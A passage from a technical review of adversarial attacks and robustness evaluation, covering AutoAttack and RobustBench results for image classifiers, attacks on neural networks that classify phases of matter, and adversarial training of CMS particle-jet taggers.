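Doldo and colleagues dispute this advantage, reporting that plain PGD is often the stronger attack. On three of seven CIFAR networks, accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than about 1.2 points, and Auto-PGD was stronger on two of the three. On the other four, Auto-PGD left accuracy between 7 and 12 points higher than PGD did. One of those four is a public network on which Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% accuracy under Auto-PGD with 100 iterations, while Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% with 500 iterations spread over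 five starts. More computation shouldn't make an attack nearly eight points weaker, so a fault in the setup seems more likely than a real advantage for plain PGD.

### AutoAttack and the figures that fell

Step size isn't the only thing that can go wrong. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of a network's scores, the outputs it computes before turning them into probabilities. Take three labels with scores of 3, 2 and 0, where the first label is correct. Multiplying all three by 1,000 leaves the prediction unchanged, but it puts the probability of the true label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that ignores scale:

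DLR = −(z_y − largest other score)/(z₁ − z₃)

z_y is the score of the true label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss equals −1/3 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when another label scores higher than the true one.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
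- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, for 100 iterations towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also towards nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The following examples are from CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

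| Training method | Published accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearisation | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% |
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| One-step training with a random start | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.21% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |

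Only the figure from Qin and colleagues did not fall. They had tested their network with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with 1,900 gradient-based iterations and the random search. The figures for PGD training and one-step training each fell by about three points.

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation turned out to be worse than PGD training, although they had looked far better. Their rows also show that choosing the step size carefully is not enough. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left them at 64% and 71% accuracy, while the same attack with targeted DLR left both at about 37%. On these networks, BIM or PGD with cross-entropy could have missed more than half of the images that an attack could break, even after the loss had leveled off.

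On MNIST, the random search was often the strongest of the four attacks. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public network to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for both versions of Auto-PGD. This two-point difference is small, but it is evidence against their conjecture, since searching at random should not beat following the gradient.

### Warning signs and checklists

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack:

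1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

They reached this list by examining nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, using a program that has no useful gradient. The attacker can run the program as usual to compute the loss, then compute the gradient as if the program had left the image unchanged. Xu and colleagues later used the same approximation for a printer and camera. PGD training was one of the other two defences,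 and the CIFAR-10 network trained that way kept 47% accuracy under attack.

The first sign matters most for papers that report both FGSM and BIM. BIM can do worse than FGSM on a single image by overshooting or stopping too soon, but over a whole test set it should do at least as well at the same budget, because an attacker could always add the FGSM result to the points that BIM tries. Ergezer and colleagues' comparison fails this check, since BIM was the weaker attack. When BIM does worse, Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the loss at each iteration and trying a smaller step if it doesn't mostly rise. (They describe the model's loss as "mostly" decreasing, presumably because they mean the attacker's objective.)

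In their evaluation checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask for a stated threat model, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, a curve of attack success against perturbation budget, and the trained model's code and weights. FGSM should never be the only attack, because Goodfellow and colleagues devised it to demonstrate linearity, not to measure robustness. A test also should not rely only on the attack used in training. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a transfer attack, an attack without gradients, and at least one comparison with random starts. Ten or more starts have worked well in practice.

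Above all, the attack should be tailored to the defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues call this an adaptive attack and give little weight to any evaluation without one. They also warn against following their list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item.

They also ask authors to combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 3 out of ten and another fools images 3 to 6. Alone, the attacks leave accuracy at 70% and 60%, but an attacker who can try both fools six images and leaves it at 40%. AutoAttack and PGD with restarts both compute accuracy this way.

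### The rankings in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking started in 2020, applies AutoAttack to every entry and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It ranks each network by its lowest measured accuracy under attack. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04% under attack, and an ordinary network scored 0.0%.

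The second entry shows why the adaptive attacks matter. It adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for the added component lowered that to 73.10%, turning an apparent gain of 1.6 points over the original network into a loss of 0.6. Further down RobustBench's list, a network based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers added transfer attacks from the model it was built on.

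For ImageNet, the standard perturbation budget is 4/255. Using up to 1,000 steps of PGD, Doldo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 59.27% for Swin-L, a large robust network. They also report 67.52% for MixedNUTS, which combines two classifiers. Both figures come from PGD, and for one of their five ImageNet models, the PGD and AutoAttack results differed by more than a percentage point.

The gap can be larger. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images. For 11 of the models, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. The choice of attack also reversed the order of two networks. A wide residual network led a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The difference under AutoAttack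 is only seven images, too few to say which network is more robust, but the lead under PGD was clearly unreliable.

The CIFAR-10 ranking has also stopped changing. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the standard budget, all published between 2018 and 2024. Its main criticism concerns the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered images, which it estimates by comparing them with ordinary models. RobustBench's own table understates this loss. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78%, only 1.1 points above the leader, but that network is much smaller than the leader and was trained without synthetic images.

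### Is the sign step the best choice?

Under a max-norm limit, all these attacks use the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. The sign gives the best single step if the loss is linear, but an iterative attack takes many steps on a curved surface, and the sign discards the size of each gradient component. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the fast gradient non-sign method, which rescales the gradient instead of taking its sign, and raw gradient descent, which omits the sign function. According to the survey, rescaling made adversarial examples transfer better to other models, which is a different aim from finding the worst case for a known model.

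*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that taking the sign amounts to dividing each gradient component by its absolute value. It proposes dividing instead by a measure of all the gradients so far, as the training algorithm AdaGrad does. Suppose a component's gradient is 0.5 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. The sign method moves the component up by α and then down by α, back to where it started. AdaGrad also moves it up by α, but then down by only about 0.2α, since 0.1/√(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.2. A weak reversal no longer cancels a strong first step, and steps shrink as gradients accumulate, which should make cycles less likely.

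The choice of loss has so far mattered more than the step rule for measuring the robustness of a known network. In Croce and Hein's comparison, momentum PGD with a step of ε/4 and cross-entropy reduced average accuracy over the 43 networks to 54.84%. Auto-PGD's adaptive steps lowered that to 54.00%, and replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

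## Neural networks that classify phases of matter

Physicists train neural networks to identify a system's phase of matter, such as magnetised or unmagnetised, from a snapshot of the system. The snapshot may be a grid of spins, an image of a cloud of cold atoms or a set of measured quantum states. An attack on a photograph succeeds only if the picture still shows what it showed before, which a person has to judge, but for some physics data a calculation can check this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter* (2019, published in *Quantum Frontiers* in 2023), Jiang, Lu and Deng attacked two of these phase classifiers and checked whether the phase itself had changed. Lu and colleagues made similar attacks on a quantum classifier.

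### Order parameters and topological invariants

An order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each spin on a grid points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. The order parameter is the magnetisation M, the absolute value of the average spin. At low temperatures most spins align and M is close to 1, which is the ferromagnetic phase. At high temperatures they point in random directions and M is close to 0, which is the paramagnetic phase. On an infinite square grid the change comes at a critical temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in units of the coupling between spins. (Jiang and colleagues give this formula but misprint its value as 2.366.)

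Topological phases differ in a topological invariant, an integer computed from the whole system, and have no local order parameter. A simple example of such an invariant is the number of times a closed loop winds around a pole, which stays the same when the loop is bent slightly.

The "true label" of a single Ising model snapshot is not always definite. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) notes that magnetisation uniquely identifies the phase in an infinite system, but a small grid can produce the same configuration both above and below the critical temperature. Training labels come from the range of temperatures in which the simulation produced the snapshot, as Arnold and Schäfer explain in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors* (2022). The best possible classifier therefore outputs a probability based on how often each range produces that configuration.

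### Attacks that flip single spins

The Ising network of Jiang and colleagues had 900 inputs, one for each spin on a 30 × 30 grid, and a single hidden layer of 100 units. They trained it on 90,000 simulated configurations at 40 temperatures, and it labelled more than 97% of test configurations correctly.

The discrete attack flips a few spins chosen by differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate flips, combines them at random and retains those that raise the loss. The search needs only the network's output probabilities, so it is a black-box attack. In one ferromagnetic configuration, a single flip lowered the network's confidence in the right label from 72% to 40%. In another, one flip changed the label, and after five flips the network assigned the wrong label with 90% confidence.

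Jiang and colleagues then multiplied the network's two weight matrices to estimate each spin's influence, and called the result an activation map. They flipped each of the 17 most influential spins in the first configuration, one at a time. Thirteen of the flips changed the label, and the other four increased the network's confidence in the correct label. The table shows three of the 17 flips, with M calculated from the direction of each flip.

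| Spin flipped | Magnetisation M | Confidence in "ferromagnetic" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 72% |
| No. 534 | 0.789 | 39.6% |
| No. 521 | 0.789 | 88.1% |
| No. 251 | 0.793 | 90.2% |

Spins 534 and 521 both pointed the same way as the majority, so flipping either one lowers the magnetisation M by 0.002. Yet one flip cut the network's confidence by 32 percentage points and the other raised it by 16. Jiang and colleagues infer that the network had not fully learned the magnetisation, to which every spin contributes equally.

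Magnetisation may be the wrong measure, however. At temperature T, the probability of a configuration with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), so an ideal classifier needs only the energy. *Machine learning phase transitions* (2023) uses the energy of each sample as the input to its Ising network. Flipping a spin affects at most four pairs of neighbours and changes E by at most 8. If an ideal classifier choosing between temperatures of 2.2 and 2.4 gives the lower one a probability of 72%, the worst possible flip multiplies the odds of that temperature by exp(−8/2.2 + 8/2.4), or 0.74, which lowers its probability to about 66%. The real network's drop to 40% is much larger, so its response is still too strong when judged by energy instead of magnetisation.

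A configuration altered by a single flip remains physically plausible, so its misclassification is hard to attribute to an input outside the physical distribution. Simulations of the Ising model commonly flip one spin at a time, so such a simulation could reach the attacked configuration in its next step. At T = 2.2 the attacked configuration is at worst about a fortieth as probable as the original, and ordinary snapshots contain many isolated reversed spins.

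The two examples were borderline cases, though, because the network gave the correct label only 72% and 80% confidence before the attack. Jiang and colleagues also tried every possible single flip on 250 configurations at each of 41 temperatures. The share of configurations where a flip fooled the network was highest near the critical temperature, so single flips are mainly a threat where the network's confidence is already low.

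### Why a sign step does not suit spins

FGSM moves every input up or down by ε, but a spin has only two possible values. Jiang and colleagues coded them as 0 and 1, so a step of 0.1 turns a 1 into 0.9 or 1.1, neither of which is a valid spin value. Rounding every input to the nearest allowed value would restore the original configuration and defeat any such attack with ε below 0.5. An attacker restricted to real configurations has to limit the number of flipped spins instead of ε. The gradient can still help choose which spins to flip by ranking them, much as the activation map did.

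To use gradient attacks, Jiang and colleagues treated each input as the average magnetisation at one site of a quantum system, which can vary continuously between the two spin values. They ran the momentum variant of BIM with a budget of 0.1 per input on a paramagnetic configuration that the network had labelled correctly with more than 99% confidence. The label changed after about three iterations, and after ten the network assigned the wrong label at least 90% confidence. Changing 900 inputs by 0.1 each can add up to a total change of 90, whereas flipping one spin is a change of 1. This difference helps to explain why the attack worked on a confident prediction.

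The objection about the physical distribution is stronger for the gradient attack. Every input value in training was exactly 0 or 1, so training did not directly constrain the network's output for values in between. The attack shows that the network is fragile as a mathematical function, but it is weaker evidence than the single flips of how the network would treat real spin data.

### Attacks on a topological classifier

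The second classifier, a convolutional network, identified the phases of a model of a three-dimensional topological insulator. The model's topological invariant, which labels the phase, depends on a parameter h. It is 0 when |h| is above 3, 1 when |h| is between 1 and 3, and −2 when |h| is below 1. Each sample uses eight real numbers between −1 and 1 to describe the quantum state at each point of a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of momenta. The network therefore has 8,000 real-valued inputs, and a sign step can be applied to them directly. After training on 5,001 simulated samples, the network was about 99% accurate.

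Jiang and colleagues attacked a neural network that classifies phases of matter with FGSM, PGD and the momentum method. Their PGD has no random start and divides the budget equally among the iterations, so it is effectively BIM with α = ε/n. At a budget of 0.2, each of the three attacks fooled the network on more than 76% of samples. They don't give separate figures for each attack, so readers cannot tell whether iterating helped.

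The eight numbers for each momentum form a vector of length 1, and a budget of 0.2 lets an attack move that vector by up to 0.57, which is not a tiny change. The changed vector can also be longer than 1, and then it does not describe any quantum state. The attacks kept each number between −1 and 1, but this does not prevent the vector from becoming too long.

They also followed the momentum attack on a single sample, but the main text and the supplement describe the same plot differently. According to the main text, the sample had an invariant of 0, and the network gave the wrong label with about 98% confidence after eight iterations. According to the supplement, the sample had an invariant of 1, the attack budget was 0.05, and confidence in the wrong label reached 98% after four iterations. As a physical check, the main text reports that the invariant computed directly from the attacked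 sample was still 0.

### Adversarial examples prepared in a diamond

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) repeated the check on real hardware in *Experimental demonstration of adversarial examples in learning topological phases*. They used a related material model, the Hopf insulator, whose invariant (the Hopf index) takes the same three values in the same ranges of h. A single electron spin at a defect in a diamond simulated the material one momentum at a time. The classifier, again a convolutional network, was 99.2% accurate on simulated validation data.

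The researchers computed adversarial examples with PGD, the momentum method and differential evolution, simulated experimental noise on them, and kept the example most resistant to that noise in each setting. Then they worked out the physical system that would produce each one, prepared its states in the diamond and measured them.

| Sample | True index | Network's label after attack | Measured index before attack | Measured index after attack |
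|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.5, gradient attack | −2 | 1 (77.6%) | −2.056 | −2.039 |
| h = 2, gradient attack | 1 | −2 (70.3%) | 1.039 | 0.952 |
| h = 3.2, gradient attack | 0 | 1 (99.8%) | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| h = 3.2, seven of 1,000 states changed | 0 | 1 (73.8%) | 0.009 | 0.073 |

The measured values are not exact integers, mainly because the grid is coarse, but each is clearly closest to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues selected the four examples for their resistance to noise, so success on all four does not give a success rate. The results do show that the network can misclassify real, physically prepared states while the invariant stays the same, which answers the objection that the attacked inputs describe no quantum state.

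The changes were moderate, with an average fidelity of 93.4% between the original and attacked states for h = 2. Zhang and colleagues seem to use the square root of the fidelity defined earlier, because only that convention reproduces the 98.99% they report for their simulated noise. Under the earlier definition, 93.4% would be about 87%.

Random noise could also fool this network, especially when part of the data was missing. Identifying a phase from only a fraction of the measurements is a supposed advantage of machine learning in such experiments. Near a phase transition, with 40% of the momentum points missing, about 68% of the simulated noise patterns changed the label. Noise that would rarely matter in a clear case can therefore cause errors where physicists are trying to locate the boundary between phases.

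### Did the networks learn the invariant?

Both papers conclude that the networks had not captured the underlying physics. The reason may simply be how the training data were made. Only h varied between samples, so the samples lie along a single curve in a space of 3,000 dimensions for the Hopf insulator and 8,000 for the other model. Any function that changes value at the right places along the curve will score well on both training and test data, even if it has nothing to do with topology. Almost every perturbation, adversarial or not, moves a sample off the curve.

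For these networks, the two explanations are compatible. The attacked samples did lie outside the training distribution, and the networks had learned a substitute for the invariant that works only inside it. The conventional calculation does not have this restriction and gave the right integer for the attacked samples too. Physicists who hope to find unknown phases need a method that works on systems unlike the training examples. The attacks do not show whether more varied training data would have fixed the problem.

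A test that does not use gradients supports the same conclusion. *Adjusted Cup-Product Neural Layer* (2026) trained a convolutional network to predict the Chern number, another topological invariant, and then multiplied the quantum state at each grid point by a random phase factor. Such factors have no physical meaning and leave the Chern number unchanged. The network's accuracy fell from 66% to 15%, no better than always guessing the most common label, while the accuracy of a layer built to ignore the phase factors rose from 93% to 95%. The changes are not small, so the altered inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but their true labels are certain.

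*Why is topology hard to learn?* (2025) describes a network with the invariant built in, so that it can represent a winding number exactly. After training, this network approximated the invariant with a precision four orders of magnitude better than an ordinary network's, but its training was much more sensitive to the initial weights.

### Adversarial training and the order parameter

Jiang and colleagues retrained the topological network on equal numbers of original and attacked samples, generating new attacks in every epoch. Accuracy under attack rose from about 60% to 98%, and accuracy on unaltered samples did not fall. The attack described above, with its success rate above 76%, would have left at most 24% accuracy before retraining, so the retraining presumably used a weaker attack. They tested each retrained network against the same method used to train it, either FGSM or PGD. Given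 how networks trained on one-step attacks fared on ImageNet, the FGSM result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

The Ising network gives a better test, because it was trained on gradient attacks and then attacked with spin flips. After FGSM training, flipping one or two spins made the network misclassify far fewer configurations. The network also gave more similar outputs for different configurations with the same magnetisation M, as it should if it responds to magnetisation. The activation map became flatter, with the standard deviation of its values falling from 0.88 to 0.20, but this is not conclusive. If every spin had the same positive weight, the score would rise with the number of up spins, yet a grid with all spins down is just as magnetised as one with all spins up. The network can treat the two alike only through its non-linear hidden units, which the map leaves out.

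Jiang and colleagues also report that retraining moved the transition temperature identified by the network from 2.255 to 2.268, closer to the exact 2.269. They found the magnetisation at which the network changed its label and converted it to a temperature with Onsager's exact formula for an infinite grid. In that formula the magnetisation drops steeply near the transition, and the two temperatures correspond to thresholds of about 0.65 and 0.48. Any threshold below 0.48 would give a temperature between 2.268 and 2.269, so it is easy to get a value this close to the exact one. A 30 × 30 grid with periodic edges still has an average magnetisation of roughly 0.65 at the critical temperature, so the original threshold is arguably better.

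In the diamond experiment, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training made their network more robust to attacks and noise but less accurate near the phase boundaries. They attribute this to a general flattening of the weights. Equal weights suit an order parameter that is an average over all sites, but there is no similar reason to expect them to suit a topological invariant.

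Recent work has mostly assumed this vulnerability. Yue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Complex-Energy Braiding Topology in a Dissipative Atomic Simulator*, report 99.93% accuracy for a Transformer that classifies topological braids. They expect it to be vulnerable to the same attacks but did not run any. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, build a network whose decisions reduce to formulas in spin correlators, which are products of nearby spins averaged over the whole grid. They tested it on measurements from arrays of 64 and 42 atoms. Because of the averaging, no spin away from the edges can count for more than another, which removes the uneven weighting that the single-spin attack exploited. Whether a gradient attack could still fool such a network remains untested.

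## Neural networks that identify particle jets

Jiang and colleagues attacked phase classifiers to find out what the networks had learned. Particle physicists instead use FGSM to prepare their networks for errors in simulated training data.

Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce quarks and gluons, most of which turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Jet tagging is the task of estimating which kind of quark or gluon started a jet. Bottom (b) quarks are especially important because the Higgs boson decays to a pair of them about 60% of the time (Sarkar 2024, *UParT*). Particles that contain a bottom or charm (c) quark typically travel a few millimetres or less before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products start at a secondary vertex, away from the collision. A tagger looks for such vertices and for tracks with a large impact parameter, the distance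 by which a track misses the collision point. Light jets, which come from gluons and from up, down and strange quarks, mostly lack these signs.

### Errors in the simulation

Physicists cannot be certain which particle started a recorded jet, so they train taggers on simulated jets, whose labels are known. The simulation only approximates how quarks turn into particles and how the detector responds. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (Sarkar, 2024) describes how CMS, one of the LHC's large detectors, corrects for the resulting mismatch. Physicists select recorded events that are rich in one kind of jet, measure how often the tagger identifies that kind (its efficiency), and correct the simulation by a scale factor, the efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation.

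Physicists also compare simulated and recorded histograms of each input. Even when these all agree within their uncertainties, the tagger can still misclassify jets because small shifts in many inputs can add up, as they do in a linear classifier under FGSM. FGSM estimates how much the worst combination of small shifts could degrade the tagger's performance.

### One ε for features with different units

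*Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 11.5 million simulated jets. The network had 184 inputs, five hidden layers of 100 units and three outputs, for bottom, charm and light jets. The inputs described up to six tracks per jet, their vertices, and summary quantities such as the total mass of the secondary vertices.

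A single ε makes no sense for raw inputs that include lengths, angles and momenta. Stein and colleagues therefore rescaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before taking the sign step. A feature with standard deviation σ then changes by εσ in its original units. If the standard deviations were 0.2 mm for impact parameters and 50 GeV for jet momenta, a step of ε = 0.05 would change them by 0.01 mm and 2.5 GeV.

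In the tests, they also limited each change to a quarter of the feature's original value x, so the actual change was

min(εσ, 0.25|x|)

At ε = 0.05, the cap takes effect when |x| is below 0.2σ. An impact parameter of 0.02 mm in the example could change by only 0.005 mm, and one of exactly zero could not change at all. The cap therefore weakens the attack especially on light jets, whose impact parameters cluster around zero. A relative limit suits a mass or a momentum, but the inputs also include each track's angle around the beam, and the limit on that angle depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

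The attack left integers, such as the number of tracks, unchanged because a jet can't have 3.05 tracks. It also left unchanged the default values that fill the empty inputs when a jet has fewer than six tracks, because shifting them would have no physical meaning. Stein and colleagues set these defaults just below the smallest real value of each feature.

The attack did not recompute the summary quantities from the altered tracks, so an attacked jet can have a vertex mass that no longer matches its tracks.

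### ROC curves and mistag rates

To separate bottom (b) jets from light jets, physicists combine the network's output probabilities into a score, P(b)/(P(b) + P(light)), and accept every jet that scores above a chosen threshold. The efficiency is the share of b jets accepted, and the mistag rate is the share of light jets accepted. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen b jet scores higher than a randomly chosen light jet, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two b jets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two light jets score 0.6 and 0.2, the b jet scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

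These measures suit tagging better than accuracy does, because accuracy depends on how common each kind of jet is in the sample and different analyses need different thresholds. But they can't be converted into the accuracy under attack that papers on image classifiers report.

FGSM with ε = 0.05 lowered the ordinary network's AUC for separating bottom jets from light jets from 0.946 to 0.883. At a mistag rate of 1%, efficiency fell from 73% to 60%, which would correspond to a scale factor of 0.82. The two efficiencies are measured at different thresholds because the attack also raises the scores of light jets. If an analysis kept its original threshold, its mistag rate would change as well.

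Stein and colleagues then trained a second network entirely on FGSM examples, with ε = 0.01 and no cap, recomputing them for every batch. On unaltered jets, it performed about as well as the ordinary network. Its AUC was 0.946 for bottom against light and 0.757 for charm against light, where the ordinary network's was 0.759. Under attack at ε = 0.05, performance on charm against light fell by 21% for the ordinary network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. If those are percentages of the AUC, the attacked values were about 0.60 and 0.69, so the ordinary network lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing and the adversarially trained one lost about a quarter.

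Longer training made the ordinary network better on unaltered jets but worse on attacked ones. This trade-off was much weaker for the adversarially trained network.

### Random noise and uniform shifts

Stein and colleagues also distorted the rescaled features without using the network's gradient. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, again limiting each change to a quarter of the original value. Adversarial training halved the resulting loss of AUC. The noise could change many features by much more than the FGSM step of 0.05, so the two tests do not compare random and worst-case changes of equal size.

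Another test shifted all features up together, or all down, by 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The size of the shift depended on how far simulation and data had disagreed for similar features in earlier studies from CMS and ATLAS, another LHC detector. The adversarially trained network did better in both directions.

Stein and colleagues did not try an iterative attack, and such attacks had fooled many image classifiers trained on one-step examples. This makes the tests with noise and uniform shifts important, because neither depends on a gradient. Gradient masking could explain some of the improvement under FGSM, but not the improvement in these tests.

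### Agreement with recorded collisions

CMS next applied the method to DeepJet, a larger tagger with 613 inputs. *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022) reports results for ε = 0.01, again scaled to each feature, with changes limited to 20% of the original value. The table gives the AUC on simulated jets.

| Task | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked |
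|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom against light | 0.963 | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| Charm against bottom | 0.897 | 0.722 | 0.884 | 0.817 |
| Charm against light | 0.774 | 0.577 | 0.763 | 0.649 |

The attack impaired DeepJet's ability to distinguish bottom jets from light jets more than it impaired the smaller network's, even though the step used on DeepJet was one-fifth as large. Stein attributes this to DeepJet's hundreds of extra inputs, although the architecture and the simulated data also differed. With DeepJet, adversarial training slightly reduced performance on unaltered jets.

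The more important test was whether the tagger's scores on recorded jets resembled its scores on simulated ones. Stein measured the difference between the two histograms, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M = (P + Q)/2, it is

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over the histogram bins. It is zero when the histograms are identical. The next table gives the divergence in thousandths, for ordinary and then adversarial training, in three selections of 2017 collisions.

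| Events rich in | Bottom against light | Charm against bottom | Charm against light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light jets | 0.358 → 0.063 | 0.353 → 0.058 | 0.947 → 0.466 |
| Charm jets | 2.632 → 1.887 | 2.350 → 3.074 | 2.263 → 1.766 |
| Bottom jets | 3.506 → 3.329 | 2.528 → 3.005 | 4.820 → 2.924 |

Agreement improved in seven of nine cases, most for light jets. Both exceptions involve separating charm jets from bottom jets. Stein explains that in the charm selection, the adversarially trained tagger separated charm jets better in the data than in the simulation. The disagreement was therefore in a favourable direction, but it would still need correcting.

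A network that gave every jet the same score would have a divergence of zero but could not tell jets apart, so better agreement alone does not make a better tagger. DeepJet's AUC fell by at most 0.013 on unaltered jets. A general loss of discrimination is therefore unlikely to explain a fivefold improvement, but it could account for part of the smaller improvements.

In *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, Stein (2023) found a similar improvement for the Particle Transformer, a newer network, trained with FGSM. That comparison covered only a light-jet selection and included only statistical uncertainties.

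### Detector errors do not follow the gradient

A misaligned detector would shift many tracks in a related way, along with the vertices reconstructed from them. FGSM instead moves every feature by the same scaled amount, each in the direction that harms this particular network. Stein (2023), in a follow-up also called *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, acknowledges this difference. Physical processes and simulation programs do not depend on the tagger's weights, so a real error is very unlikely to point exactly in the worst direction.

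For a linear score with 184 equally important features, the sign step has about 14 times the typical effect of random shifts of the same size. Real errors are correlated, so their effect could fall anywhere between the two. The scale factor of 0.82 is therefore a stress-test result rather than a forecast.

Stein replies that physicists need a tagger that tolerates the difference between simulation and data, and that FGSM training is a way to get one. The noise tests, the uniform shifts and the comparison with recorded jets all support this. Stein also plotted the loss for one jet while varying two of its features by up to half a standard deviation. The loss surface was flatter after adversarial training, although one jet and two features are weak evidence about a network with 184 inputs.

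The reply covers only some kinds of error. Stein concedes that adversarial training can hardly deal with differences between theoretical models of how jets form. If the simulation produces the wrong mix of particles within a jet, small shifts to the jet's features cannot reproduce the mistake.

### From FGSM to a normalised gradient

Stein proposed dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign, so that the features to which the network is most sensitive move furthest. De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, developed this into the Rectified Normed Gradient Method (R-NGM):

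x′ = x + ε g/‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the Euclidean counterpart of the sign step, and every jet moves the same total distance ε.

De Moor abandoned FGSM because training the Particle Transformer on FGSM examples caused catastrophic overfitting, and accuracy fell even on unaltered jets. This seems to conflict with Stein's success on the same architecture. Stein kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss, which works like early stopping and may have avoided the overfitting, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways. PGD would have been too slow, since six steps per jet would have lengthened training from a day to about a week.

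De Moor also changed the training objective. Half of the training steps used unaltered jets, while the rest used attacked jets and added a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions before and after the attack. In simulation, the resulting tagger performed as well as an ordinarily trained one on unaltered jets and better under FGSM, R-NGM and a related attack that scales each feature by its spread. The average gradient with respect to the charged-particle inputs was a tenth as long as before.

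Small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking, so De Moor attacked the new tagger with adversarial examples generated using the ordinary tagger. These reduced its performance less than the white-box attack did, as expected if the white-box gradients are useful. An iterative attack would have been a stronger test for masking.

R-NGM only partly addresses the objection to FGSM. It no longer moves every feature equally, but it follows the gradient, which reflects what the network is sensitive to, and a detector error need not follow that pattern. R-NGM also depends more than FGSM on how the inputs are scaled. Expressing a length in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its gradient ten times smaller and each unit of change ten times shorter, so the feature moves about a hundredth as far, compared with a tenth as far under FGSM.

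### The Unified Particle Transformer

CMS trained its Unified Particle Transformer (UParT) with R-NGM and began using it in data-taking in 2024. UParT identifies strange-quark jets and decays of the tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron), as well as bottom and charm jets. CMS also retrained it for collisions between lead nuclei. In a talk on UParT, Sarkar reports that it was again more robust to the attack than after ordinary training.

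CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares several taggers on simulated collisions. The table gives their efficiency for b jets at three mistag rates, with charm and light jets counted together as background.

| Tagger | Adversarial training | 10% mistag | 1% mistag | 0.1% mistag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.7% |
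| RobustParT | Yes | 90.9% | 81.7% | 68.7% |
| ParticleNet | No | 95.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% |
| UParT, first version | Yes | 95.1% | 85.4% | 71.8% |
| UParT, second version | Yes | 95.5% | 85.9% | 73.4% |

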